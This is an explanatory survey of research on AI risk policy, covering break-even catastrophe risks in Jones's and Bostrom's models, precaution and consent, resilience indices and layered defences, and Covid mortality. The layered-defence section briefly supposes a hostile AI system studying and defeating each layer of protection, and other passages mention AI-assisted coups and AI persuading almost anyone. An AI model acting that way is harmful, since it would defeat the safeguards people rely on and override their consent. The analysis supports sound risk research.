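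Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if it implies that a wide range of futures is nearly as good as the best, and "fussy" if it implies that very few are. A utilitarian who thinks value keeps growing with the number of happy lives has a fussy view, because a utopia confined to one planet would leave almost all the universe's resources unused. A view with an upper limit on value can be more easygoing. If a common-sense utopia reaches 90% of the limit, a civilisation a billion times larger can add at most the remaining 10%.

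MacAskill and Assadi admit that an upper limit on value is intuitive. Few people would swap a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But they don't think the limit is enough to defend maxipok, and they think people should allow for their moral views being wrong.

### Objections to survival times value

Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all converge on the best path. Wiser people with better technology would discover what is right and do it, so F would be high for almost any civilisation that survived. Maxipok would then be a good rule, since almost all futures would be either excellent or nearly worthless.

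Great wealth could also help, because a person who already has everything money can buy might spend the rest on doing good, even if they care about it only slightly. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect as much as possible. The desire to be the richest person in the world disappears in anyone who achieves it, but if many people share it, they could compete for wealth without end. Others might use whole galaxies to build temples to their god. An immortal dictator could also learn what is right and ignore it. MacAskill and Assadi only have to show that convergence is uncertain, and the possibility of such a dictator is enough to show it.

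A more basic problem is that the future could be worse than no future. If suffering outweighed everything good and F were −10%, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% would lower the product from −0.08 to −0.10. Forethought assumes that F is positive. The model of ten factors, each between 0 and 1, can't produce a negative value, so it leaves out some of the worst outcomes people fear.

The multiplication can also lead to implausible conclusions. With a hundred factors at 80% each, the expected future would have about two ten-billionths of the best possible value. Almost any chance of improving it would then seem more important than preventing extinction. The same problem with tiny fractions and enormous payoffs weakens Bostrom's argument. The percentages can also make a good future sound bleak. A future with 1% of attainable value might be far happier than any society so far.

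MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his own position is that it is difficult to do anything useful. A company can fund alignment research and a foundation can stockpile masks without anyone's permission. But rights for digital minds and rules for sharing out space probably require international agreements, and many people would resist them out of self-interest. Fear of death also gives people a reason to support work on survival, and they have no similar motive to care how distant galaxies are used. The *Supplement* calculates that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all.

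New fields also take years to become useful, and superintelligence might arrive first. These objections are persuasive against the more exotic projects, but less so against work to prevent an AI-assisted coup. Almost anyone can oppose such a coup without a theory of the best possible future. It could happen soon, would affect people now alive, and might ruin the future permanently.

### Criteria for policy on superintelligence

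Governments can't wait for philosophers to agree on a standard, so in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities people already have. For example, they ask how much weight someone who values economic equality today should give it in the new circumstances. People who start with different priorities may still have reason to change them in similar directions, which the paper compares to the arrows in a vector field. It sorts these directions into efficiency, allocation, population and process.

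Efficiency means getting as much as possible out of the technology. Because the potential gains and losses are so large, policy should give extra weight to safety research, political stability, and progress fast enough to benefit people alive today. It should also prepare for emergencies. If someone discovered a cheap way to build a doomsday weapon, stopping its spread might require worldwide surveillance or a single authority that no country could defy.

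Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness requires giving everyone some of the benefits of superintelligence, because everyone shares the risk. Even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die if it goes wrong. Extreme wealth would make sharing the benefits cheap. If the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, a basic income of $40,000 for everyone alive in 2018 would cost only 5% of it. At that point, whether the rich gave anything would matter more than how much they gave.

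The same reasoning applies less well to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. Since nobody knows who will end up with power, people have a selfish reason to agree in advance to spread it widely. This agreement would favour the self-governing world over the rich one, unless the twelve rulers had accepted firm limits on what they could do to everyone else.

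The population criteria cover new beings, especially digital minds. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computations that are morally wrong in themselves, such as ones that contain a mind in pain. People could commit mind crime without noticing, because a suffering program may have no face or voice, it is unclear what would hurt it, and developers create and discard huge numbers of AI agents during training. By the total-welfare standard, even a small chance that digital minds suffer could matter a great deal if they make up most of the minds that ever exist.

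Digital minds could cause political problems even if everyone treated them well. If each had a vote and could copy itself overnight, whoever could pay for the most copies would win elections. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or accept that elections could be bought. One option is to make copies share their original's vote, so that copying adds no influence. Society would also need limits on copying to keep the population from growing until most minds had barely enough to survive on.

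The process criteria concern how people make decisions. Leaders would need good judgement, enough technical knowledge to question their experts, and the ability to act quickly or to slow AI down. They would also have to rethink familiar principles. For example, consent normally makes a deal acceptable, but it would mean little if an AI system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had their own capable AI adviser.

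These criteria can conflict, and the paper includes no method for weighing them. An authority strong enough to stop every doomsday weapon would also be strong enough to rule without anyone's consent. Two governments that accepted every item on the list might still disagree about whether to create that authority, depending on whether they feared the weapons or tyranny more.

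## How much risk of catastrophe are the benefits worth?

Published calculations of the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI range from below 1% to 97%. The result depends mostly on how much extra wealth is worth to people who already live comfortably, and on whether AI would also lengthen their lives.

### A simple gamble

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied standard economics to the problem in a working paper that became a 2024 article in *American Economic Review: Insights*. A stripped-down version of his model needs only one choice. Suppose everyone now consumes c₀ a year. If people build the AI, everyone dies at once with probability d, and otherwise everyone consumes c₁ from then on. Let u(c) be the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counting as zero. The gamble is worth taking if

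(1 − d) × u(c₁) > u(c₀)

so the break-even risk is 1 − u(c₀)/u(c₁).

The calculation depends on how much people value being alive compared with having more to spend. US estimates of the value of saving a 40-year-old's life are around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so Jones values a year of life at six years' consumption.

Suppose AI would raise consumption tenfold, from 1 today to 10. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and Jones's figure gives u(c) = 6 + ln c. Wellbeing then rises from 6 to 8.3, and the break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

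Economists use relative risk aversion, γ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With a γ of 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. The same tenfold gain then raises wellbeing only from 6 to 6.9, so the break-even risk drops to 13%. The break-even risk can never exceed 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, because even infinite wealth can't lift wellbeing above 7. With a γ of 3, the ceiling is below 8%.

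The curvature of utility decides the result because it determines how much people can gain. They risk all 6 units of wellbeing, and with a γ of 2 they can gain at most one more. As Jones (2025) puts it in a set of slides, people need more years to enjoy what they have, not a fourth flat-screen television. With logarithmic utility the gains have no limit, so a 400-fold rise in consumption would justify a 50% risk of everyone dying. I doubt many people would take that bet, which is a good reason to prefer the more cautious versions of the model.

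Poorer people should accept more risk. If γ is 2 for everyone, a person who consumes half as much as the average American starts with a wellbeing of 5, and a tenfold increase in consumption would raise it to 6.8. Their break-even risk is 26%, twice the average American's. A single limit on risk for the whole world will therefore be too high for some people and too low for others, even if they all agree about the danger.

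### When the gamble can stop

In Jones's first model, people choose how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, so a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should start. As they get richer, each year of life becomes worth more, and they should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption.

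With logarithmic utility, people should stop using the AI after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. With a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility, because 12% is more than 10%. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the point. Somewhere between 1% and 2%, the best policy changes from decades of rapid growth to an immediate stop, and nobody can currently estimate the risk that precisely.

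### Longer lives change the answer

In Jones's other model the danger comes all at once, and without AI the economy still grows by 2% a year. He compares that with growth of 10% a year, and with an immediate "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite. He also asks what happens if AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The break-even risks are:

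| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a γ of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the 14% ceiling in the simple gamble. The limit is lower because people would eventually get rich without AI too, so AI mostly makes them rich sooner.

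Longer lives matter much more than infinite wealth, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra televisions do. Jones says longer lives are measured in the same units as the risk, because a person can die of cancer or be killed by AI, and only the total chance of dying counts. At his discount rate, halving the death rate makes the future worth about a third more, which would justify a 25% risk even if nobody became richer.

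Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the break-even risk. With a γ of 2 and a much lower discount rate, the break-even risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but rises to 91% if they get longer. I wouldn't put much trust in the 91%, because Jones keeps the birth rate constant. A lower death rate then makes the population grow faster forever, and with almost no discounting this outweighs everything else. In a simpler example, Jones fixes the number of births each year, and doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

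Even the 50% figure depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same risk of dying in both cases, but only the first could end humanity. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and that this could lower all of his limits. The high figures also depend on AI being the only way to get longer lives. If ordinary medicine could halve the death rate in 50 years, AI would only bring that benefit sooner.

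### Paying to lower the risk

People can also act to reduce the risk. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. In the published version, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if he gives no weight to future generations.

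How much to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. A reduction of only a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 per person, or $500 a year for 20 years. Nobody knows how much safety a billion dollars buys, and Gilson (2026) reports that Jones himself won't name an exact figure. Still, his argument for spending relies on weaker assumptions than his argument about whether to gamble, since a person can support the spending without deciding whether utility is logarithmic.

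### Delay costs lives too

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what would be best for people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will die within a century or so unless medicine changes dramatically. He therefore likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. His conclusion is very different from the argument he is best known for, that safety matters far more than speed.

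Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If d is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at launch, launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − d) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

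The better question is when to launch, since safety research could lower the risk in the meantime. Solving Bostrom's basic timing model shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and p is nearly 19%. A world that starts at 20% should then wait just eight months. If the risk halves every year, p is 3.4%, and the wait is two years and seven months. Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

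The conclusion that people should launch something with a 19% chance of killing them all is startling. It follows because each year of waiting deprives one person in forty of their chance at 1,400 years of life, and a small improvement in safety doesn't make up for that loss.

The result depends a lot on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, the highest risk at which they should launch immediately drops from 97% to 44%, because most of those 1,400 years are too far off to count for much. Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years gradually lose their value and life after superintelligence is twice as good. In that version, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait more than eight years and launch when the risk is still 21%.

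### When a short pause pays

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing about it, and could use the system to help them. He expects this to make safety research very productive for a while. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down at the end.

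In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available now. Research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each of these pauses ends exactly when research slows down in the scenario, so their lengths follow directly from his assumptions about research, for which he has no data. Still, his general point that a pause should last as long as it is productive seems right.

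Testing removes the need to fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom adds tests that very dangerous systems usually fail, so people launch early if the results are good and late if they are bad. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from a year and a half to three years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Testing helps only if the people in charge would stop after a bad result.

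Other calculations leave room for waiting. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's first model so that a pause could improve safety, and a 2025 correction showed that pausing is sometimes the best choice. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), humanity can rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish people who want to live longer should accept even more. Better safety techniques could persuade such people to launch AGI sooner, so the overall danger might not fall.

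A badly designed pause could also do harm. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, and a ban that some countries ignored would leave the work to the least cooperative countries. Computers would keep improving during a ban, so progress could be explosive when it ended. The ban might also never end. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and stops when a rival catches up. Such a pause may be very short, since he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead.

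### Who is missing from the calculation?

The most obvious objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. If future generations matter much, a safer start is worth a few years' delay. Bostrom acknowledges this omission and says he doesn't endorse a view that excludes them as the whole truth. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, at a time when AI companies are looking for reasons to hurry.

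The paper's wording partly supports him. Bostrom states his assumptions early, but the line about surgery reads like a general judgment on AI development. He has conceded that people may well quote the paper carelessly.

Leaving out future people may also misrepresent living people, many of whom want their grandchildren to have children or want humanity to continue. Bostrom does count concern for living relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, since the young want their grandparents to live as much as the old want their grandchildren to be safe. There is no opposing concern to cancel out concern for people not yet born. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one defender of the paper replies that this concern is weak in practice, citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked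 in the simplest way. But even a weak preference could lower the acceptable risk a lot if billions of people hold it.

Another critic in that discussion applies this reasoning to earlier generations. Suppose a medieval king had an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone. The expected lifespan is 70 years, more than the 40 they had, so on the simplest version of Bostrom's argument they should all drink it. Bostrom's more careful versions would reject this bet, but a view that ignores descendants leaves out the main reason it would have been a mistake, which is that later generations would probably never have existed.

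### Precaution

Some people reject weighing a chance of extinction against a chance of riches. The most familiar alternative is the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty shouldn't delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The same reasoning supports AI testing and security now, before anyone has proved that the danger is real. The principle is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't settle how much of AI's benefits to give up to reduce the risk.

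A stronger version forbids a technology until its developers show that it is safe. This would rule out superintelligence for the foreseeable future, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. But a ban has its own dangers. People would die of diseases that AI might have cured, and a government strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere could become a tyranny. Nobody can prove that a ban is safe either, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids both building superintelligence and banning it.

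Its defenders reply, with good reason, that humanity can end a delay but can't undo extinction. This makes precaution a much better argument for delaying superintelligence than for giving it up forever.

### Avoiding the worst case

Another rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under this rule, people should never build superintelligence if it could kill everyone and going without it would mean only ordinary lives and deaths.

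The philosopher John Rawls thought this rule made sense only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than they can be sure of, and have other options that could end in disaster. A comfortable country with a γ of 2 or 3 comes close to meeting all three conditions, but a woman with terminal cancer doesn't meet the second, because she cares enormously about what she could gain.

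The rule also gives no guidance if both options have the same worst case. A world without superintelligence could still destroy itself with engineered diseases, and AI might have prevented that. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it treats a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction the same as a 50% chance.

### Limits on tolerable risk

Nuclear regulators use probabilities, but they also set a limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

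AI would pass this test on some estimates but not others. Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is 100 times the limit. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimate of 2% by 2050 is far lower. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of dying in it would be about 1 in 12,000 a year, just inside the limit.

Regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. Under the British guidance, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance of happening is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, the limit for an accident that killed eight billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, and no test could show that an AI system was that safe.

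Nuclear engineers have decades of data on reactors, but a developer of superintelligence would have no comparable data and could meet almost any risk limit by choosing convenient assumptions. A limit on each project would also let the total risk grow with the number of projects. The approach is still useful because it requires developers to keep reducing risk even below the limit, which fits Jones's case for spending more on safety.

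### The consent of those at risk

Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out the patient's consent, which every hospital requires. Häggström argues that nobody should take such a gamble with other people's lives without asking them. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and instead proposes requiring the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to risk everyone's death in exchange for a thousand-year life, even if the risk were 1%.

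A vote would at least stop a few executives from deciding for everyone. But a surgeon can operate only on the patients who agree, while a majority vote for superintelligence would impose the risk on the minority too. A majority vote against it would take away what might be the only chance of survival for people who are old or ill. Bostrom points out that old and young people have conflicting interests, since someone of 15 can wait 20 years for a safer launch and someone of 85 can't. Children and future generations couldn't vote at all. Informed consent would also be difficult, because experts can't tell voters whether the risk is 2% or 25%.

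## How can a society's resilience be measured?

The most direct way to measure resilience is to wait for a shock and record how much a society can still do. Suppose a hospital normally treats 100 patients a day. A cyberattack cuts this to 40, and the hospital recovers steadily over ten days, so about 300 people miss treatment. Another hospital falls only to 70 but takes 30 days to recover, and 450 people miss treatment. The second hospital looks better on the first day but does worse overall. In symbols, resilience over a period T is

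R = (1/T) × ∫ Q(t)/Q₀ dt, taken from 0 to T

where Q(t) is what the hospital does on day t and Q₀ is what it normally does. Over 30 days the first hospital scores 90% and the second 85%.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on which places could best withstand a global catastrophe, and defines the degree of resilience in much the same way. It compares what a society sustains after a shock with either the level before the shock or the minimum people need to survive. The choice of baseline matters because losing 30% of a city's water could leave its residents uncomfortable or dying, depending on how much the city had to spare.

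This method works only after the event, and nobody has a record of how countries cope with advanced AI. Researchers therefore build indices from conditions they can observe now.

### What an index tries to capture

Suppose criminals use AI to attack a country's banks. Four things affect how badly it goes:

- **Exposure** is whether the hazard can reach people at all. A country where everyone banks online is more exposed than one that runs on cash.
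- **Vulnerability** is the set of background conditions that make damage likely, such as old software or a poor population with no savings.
- **Coping capacity** is what helps in the immediate aftermath, such as a team that can restore the payment system by Monday.
- **Adaptive capacity** is what lowers the risk over the following years, such as better security standards and more trained staff.

The categories overlap. A spare hospital bed could count as a background condition or as a resource for coping, and an index that counts it under both gives it double weight.

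### An index for AI risk

Developers test what their models can do, but the harm also depends on where people use them. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to assess that other half of the risk, usually for a whole country. They first define the capacities that should matter, based on how an attack would cause harm, and then look for something measurable to stand in for each. Their prototype covers two kinds of attack and treats exposure as part of vulnerability. Some of its indicators are:

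| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Internet use, share of firms attacked | Hospital beds, infant mortality, terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response, speed of installing security patches | Medical stockpiles, trained responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Future supply of security staff, security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term planning |

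Some of the stand-ins are imprecise. For example, the prototype uses the number of developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to represent the number of cybersecurity professionals, though most programmers aren't security experts. The prototype also omits loss of control. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but found the definitions too undeveloped to say what a well-prepared country would look like.

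Applying the framework to Australia showed that a country's practices can fall far short of its ranking. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. The index mostly measures commitments, such as laws, strategies and official bodies, and a country can have all of these while its ministries neglect software updates. Biological preparedness was similarly uneven. Australia had a perfect score for real-time disease surveillance but didn't require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

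Even accurate data can be hard to interpret. About 30% of Australian firms with ten or more employees reported cyber incidents, compared with an average of 20% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australian firms may be easier targets, or they may be better at noticing attacks. Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score because they had no standard for how much resilience is enough. Ranking countries against each other would not provide one, since even the highest-ranked countries could be unprepared.

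### Why rankings are unreliable

An overall score also requires weights, and the right weights depend on the disaster. Isolation helps in a pandemic, while industry helps when a volcanic eruption dims the sun and a country has to turn paper mills into food factories. Suppose an island scores 90 for isolation and 40 for industry, while a mainland country scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, the island scores higher overall, 65 to 60. If industry counts double, the mainland country scores higher, 63 to 57.

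Jehn and colleagues therefore decline to produce a composite ranking. They found no place resilient to every catastrophe they considered. Australia came closest, but partly because it appears often in the literature. Their count included both the countries that studies named and those they inferred were resilient from the factors in those studies. New Zealand has many recorded weaknesses partly because researchers have studied it heavily. Their more useful finding is that good government, low inequality and social trust seem to help in every type of catastrophe and rarely conflict with one another.

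A good test of a resilience index is whether it predicts how well countries cope with a real crisis. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' readiness for outbreaks, predicted Covid-19 outcomes imperfectly, and no comparable test exists for resilience to AI. Until one does, a surprise drill that measures how long a ministry takes to restore its records would be better evidence of resilience than the ministry's written plan.

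### What companies add or take away

A country's exposure to AI depends partly on the companies that sell AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. These companies decide how much their agents may do without permission and how easily customers can stop them. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to such companies. It uses 16 indicators, including how widely a company deploys its agents, whether users can halt them quickly, and whether the company repairs the harm they cause.

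In a trial, the team searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. Coverage was strongest where Microsoft can sell products that improve resilience, such as security software and tools for verifying an agent's identity. It was weakest on commitments that could cost the company money, such as firm limits on risk, emergency shutdowns, public reports of incidents and compensation for people harmed. Microsoft's researchers had studied some of these problems seriously, but the company had made few matching commitments.

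The pattern makes commercial sense, but it comes from one company, and the method measures what Microsoft publishes rather than what it does, so a firm could improve its profile just by hiring better writers. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the practices, and they suggest checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Regulators should wait for that check before relying on the indicators.

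### Layers of defence

Indices list a society's strengths without showing how they combine to stop a disaster. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. This definition of "resilience" is narrower than the usual one, which would also include much of the response layer.

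The probability that a given danger causes extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. If c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 1%, then p is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

Halving any of the three failure rates halves p, so the best layer to strengthen is the one whose failure rate is cheapest to halve. In this example, lowering e by half a percentage point would halve the risk, while lowering c by the same amount would reduce it by only a twentieth. A layer that almost always fails may not be worth the money. Once a large asteroid has hit, for example, little can keep the damage local, so it is better to spend on deflecting asteroids and storing food. But the cheapest improvements in any layer run out, so Cotton-Barratt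 and colleagues recommend that a large budget cover all three.

The halving rule counts only extinction. Prevention also avoids the far more common disasters that would kill many people without threatening the species, so anyone who cares about those deaths should spend more on prevention than the rule suggests.

### When one cause defeats every layer

Suppose each of three layers fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that in 5% of cases a single cause defeats all three at once, and that the layers fail independently in the rest. The total is

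0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8%

which is seven times as high. Making each layer twice as reliable would help surprisingly little. It would cut the independent figure from 0.8% to 0.1%, but the figure with a common cause only from 5.8% to 5.1%. Halving the chance of the common cause would bring it down to 3.3%.

The formula with c, g and e still works here, because g and e are the chances of failure after the earlier layers have failed. In the example, the first layer fails 24% of the time, the second fails in 37% of those cases, and the third fails in 65% of the cases where the first two have both failed. The rates rise because each failure makes it more likely that the common cause is present. An official who tested the third layer on a normal day and found a 20% failure rate would be badly overconfident.

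Common causes, which can defeat several layers of defence at once, can be mundane. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. Gandhi and colleagues recount how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and telecommunications at the same time in July 2024, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. A hostile AI system would be a worse common cause because, unlike a storm, it could study the layers and plan to defeat each of them. Experience with storms is therefore a poor guide to how well layered defences would hold against an intelligent opponent.

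### How often shocks overlap

A compound shock can overwhelm even good defences. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened after a terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, in Tenerife. The crowding there forced planes to taxi on the runway, and two collided. Covid-19 likewise reached the Horn of Africa while the region was dealing with locusts and floods.

A simple model shows how quickly such overlaps become common. Suppose shocks arrive at random, once every five years on average, and each takes three years to recover from. The number of unfinished recoveries at any moment then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many random, independent events fall within a given period. Its mean, m, is 3/5, or 0.6. The chance that at least two recoveries are under way is

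1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. This comes to about 12%. If shocks arrive twice as often, m is 1.2 and the chance rises to about 34%, so doubling the number of shocks nearly triples the time a society spends in a compound shock.

Recovery time matters as much as frequency. If shocks became twice as frequent but each recovery took 18 months, the overlap would stay at 12%. Governments can't do much about how often volcanoes erupt, but they can shorten recovery by stockpiling transformers and training extra nurses.

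The model assumes that the average rate of shocks stays constant, that one shock doesn't make another more likely, and that a second shock doesn't slow recovery from the first. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since both recoveries need the same engineers and money. At the other extreme, a society that could recover from only one shock at a time would have at least two unresolved shocks 27% of the time at the original rate. At the doubled rate, unresolved shocks would keep accumulating.

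### How global stresses feed one another

The assumption that shocks are independent is doubtful too. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), a report from Canada's Cascade Institute research centre, distinguishes slow "stresses" from sudden "triggers". Lightning triggers a forest fire, but years of drought determine how far it spreads. Researchers can track stresses for decades, while triggers are mostly unpredictable.

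The report identifies 14 stresses that weaken nine global systems, such as food, energy, health and the economy. One stress can weaken several systems at once, as when a warming climate damages both harvests and power lines. Damage in one system can also become a stress on another. Clearing forests, for example, brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals and their diseases, which makes pandemics more likely. Some stresses reinforce each other. A hotter climate makes international politics less stable, which makes it harder to agree on cutting emissions.

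The spread of AI is one of the 14 stresses. It acts on six of the nine systems, for example by displacing workers, using electricity and water, and spreading misinformation. It also gives great powers another reason to race, which adds to geopolitical tension, already a stress.

Lawrence and colleagues also describe how systems become fragile when their parts are too alike, too tightly connected, or too dependent on a few hubs. An economy in which every bank and hospital relied on the same few AI models would have all three weaknesses, even if each model worked well.

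The account describes stresses better than it measures them. As the report acknowledges, the number of systems a stress affects shows how widespread it is, not how severe. Its list comes from a survey of other organisations' risk reports, so it may omit risks that they missed. It also doesn't estimate how much one stress increases another, which is needed to correct the 12% in the simple model. Because almost any event can serve as a trigger, the theory can explain nearly every crisis in hindsight. A convincing test would be to name the most stressed systems in advance and see whether they fail more often than the others.

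### Resilience can protect the wrong things

Resilience to one kind of shock can make a society more vulnerable to others. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk* gives the example of rice farming in Nepal and Spain, where preparing for fairly predictable fluctuations left farmers vulnerable to slower, longer-term changes. Societies also tend to cut spare capacity to save money when they haven't needed it for a while, so a high resilience score from five years ago may reflect stockpiles that no longer exist.

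Harmful systems can be resilient too. The Stockholm Resilience Centre gives the example of fossil fuel economies, which powerful interests protect against change. It also notes that war, influenza and depression a century ago led to fascist regimes as well as welfare states. A company can also be resilient at society's expense, like the tobacco firm Simons and colleagues mention, which thrives in a recession.

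A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power might withstand strikes, sanctions and famine. It would do well on indicators such as tax revenue and control of territory, which Gandhi and colleagues suggest as measures of state capacity, although they also suggest measuring democracy. The hospital formula has the same weakness. A regime that stays in power while its people starve scores nearly 100% if Q measures the government's ability to function, but very low if Q measures how many people have enough to eat.

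## How well do institutions withstand pandemics?

Covid-19 is the best test so far of how institutions handle a pandemic, because it reached nearly every country within months and researchers have measured its effects in detail. The World Health Organization estimates that 22.1 million more people died between 2020 and 2023 than would have died in normal times. Countries reported only 7 million deaths from the disease, according to Down To Earth's *COVID-19*. The higher figure is about 0.3% of humanity, far below the 10% threshold that some forecasters use to define a global catastrophe.

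### Who died

Excess death rates during the COVID-19 pandemic varied widely between countries. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* puts Bulgaria's excess deaths at an average of 521 per 100,000 people a year over 2020 and 2021, the highest rate in the world. In Japan, New Zealand, Taiwan and four other places, fewer people died in those two years than expected from past trends.

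Excess deaths include people the virus killed and people who died because they couldn't get care for other conditions. To separate the two, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) subtracted officially reported Covid deaths from total excess deaths in 59 countries. After this subtraction, rich countries had almost no excess deaths left, but deaths in the typical emerging economy were still about 10% above normal in 2020 and 2021.

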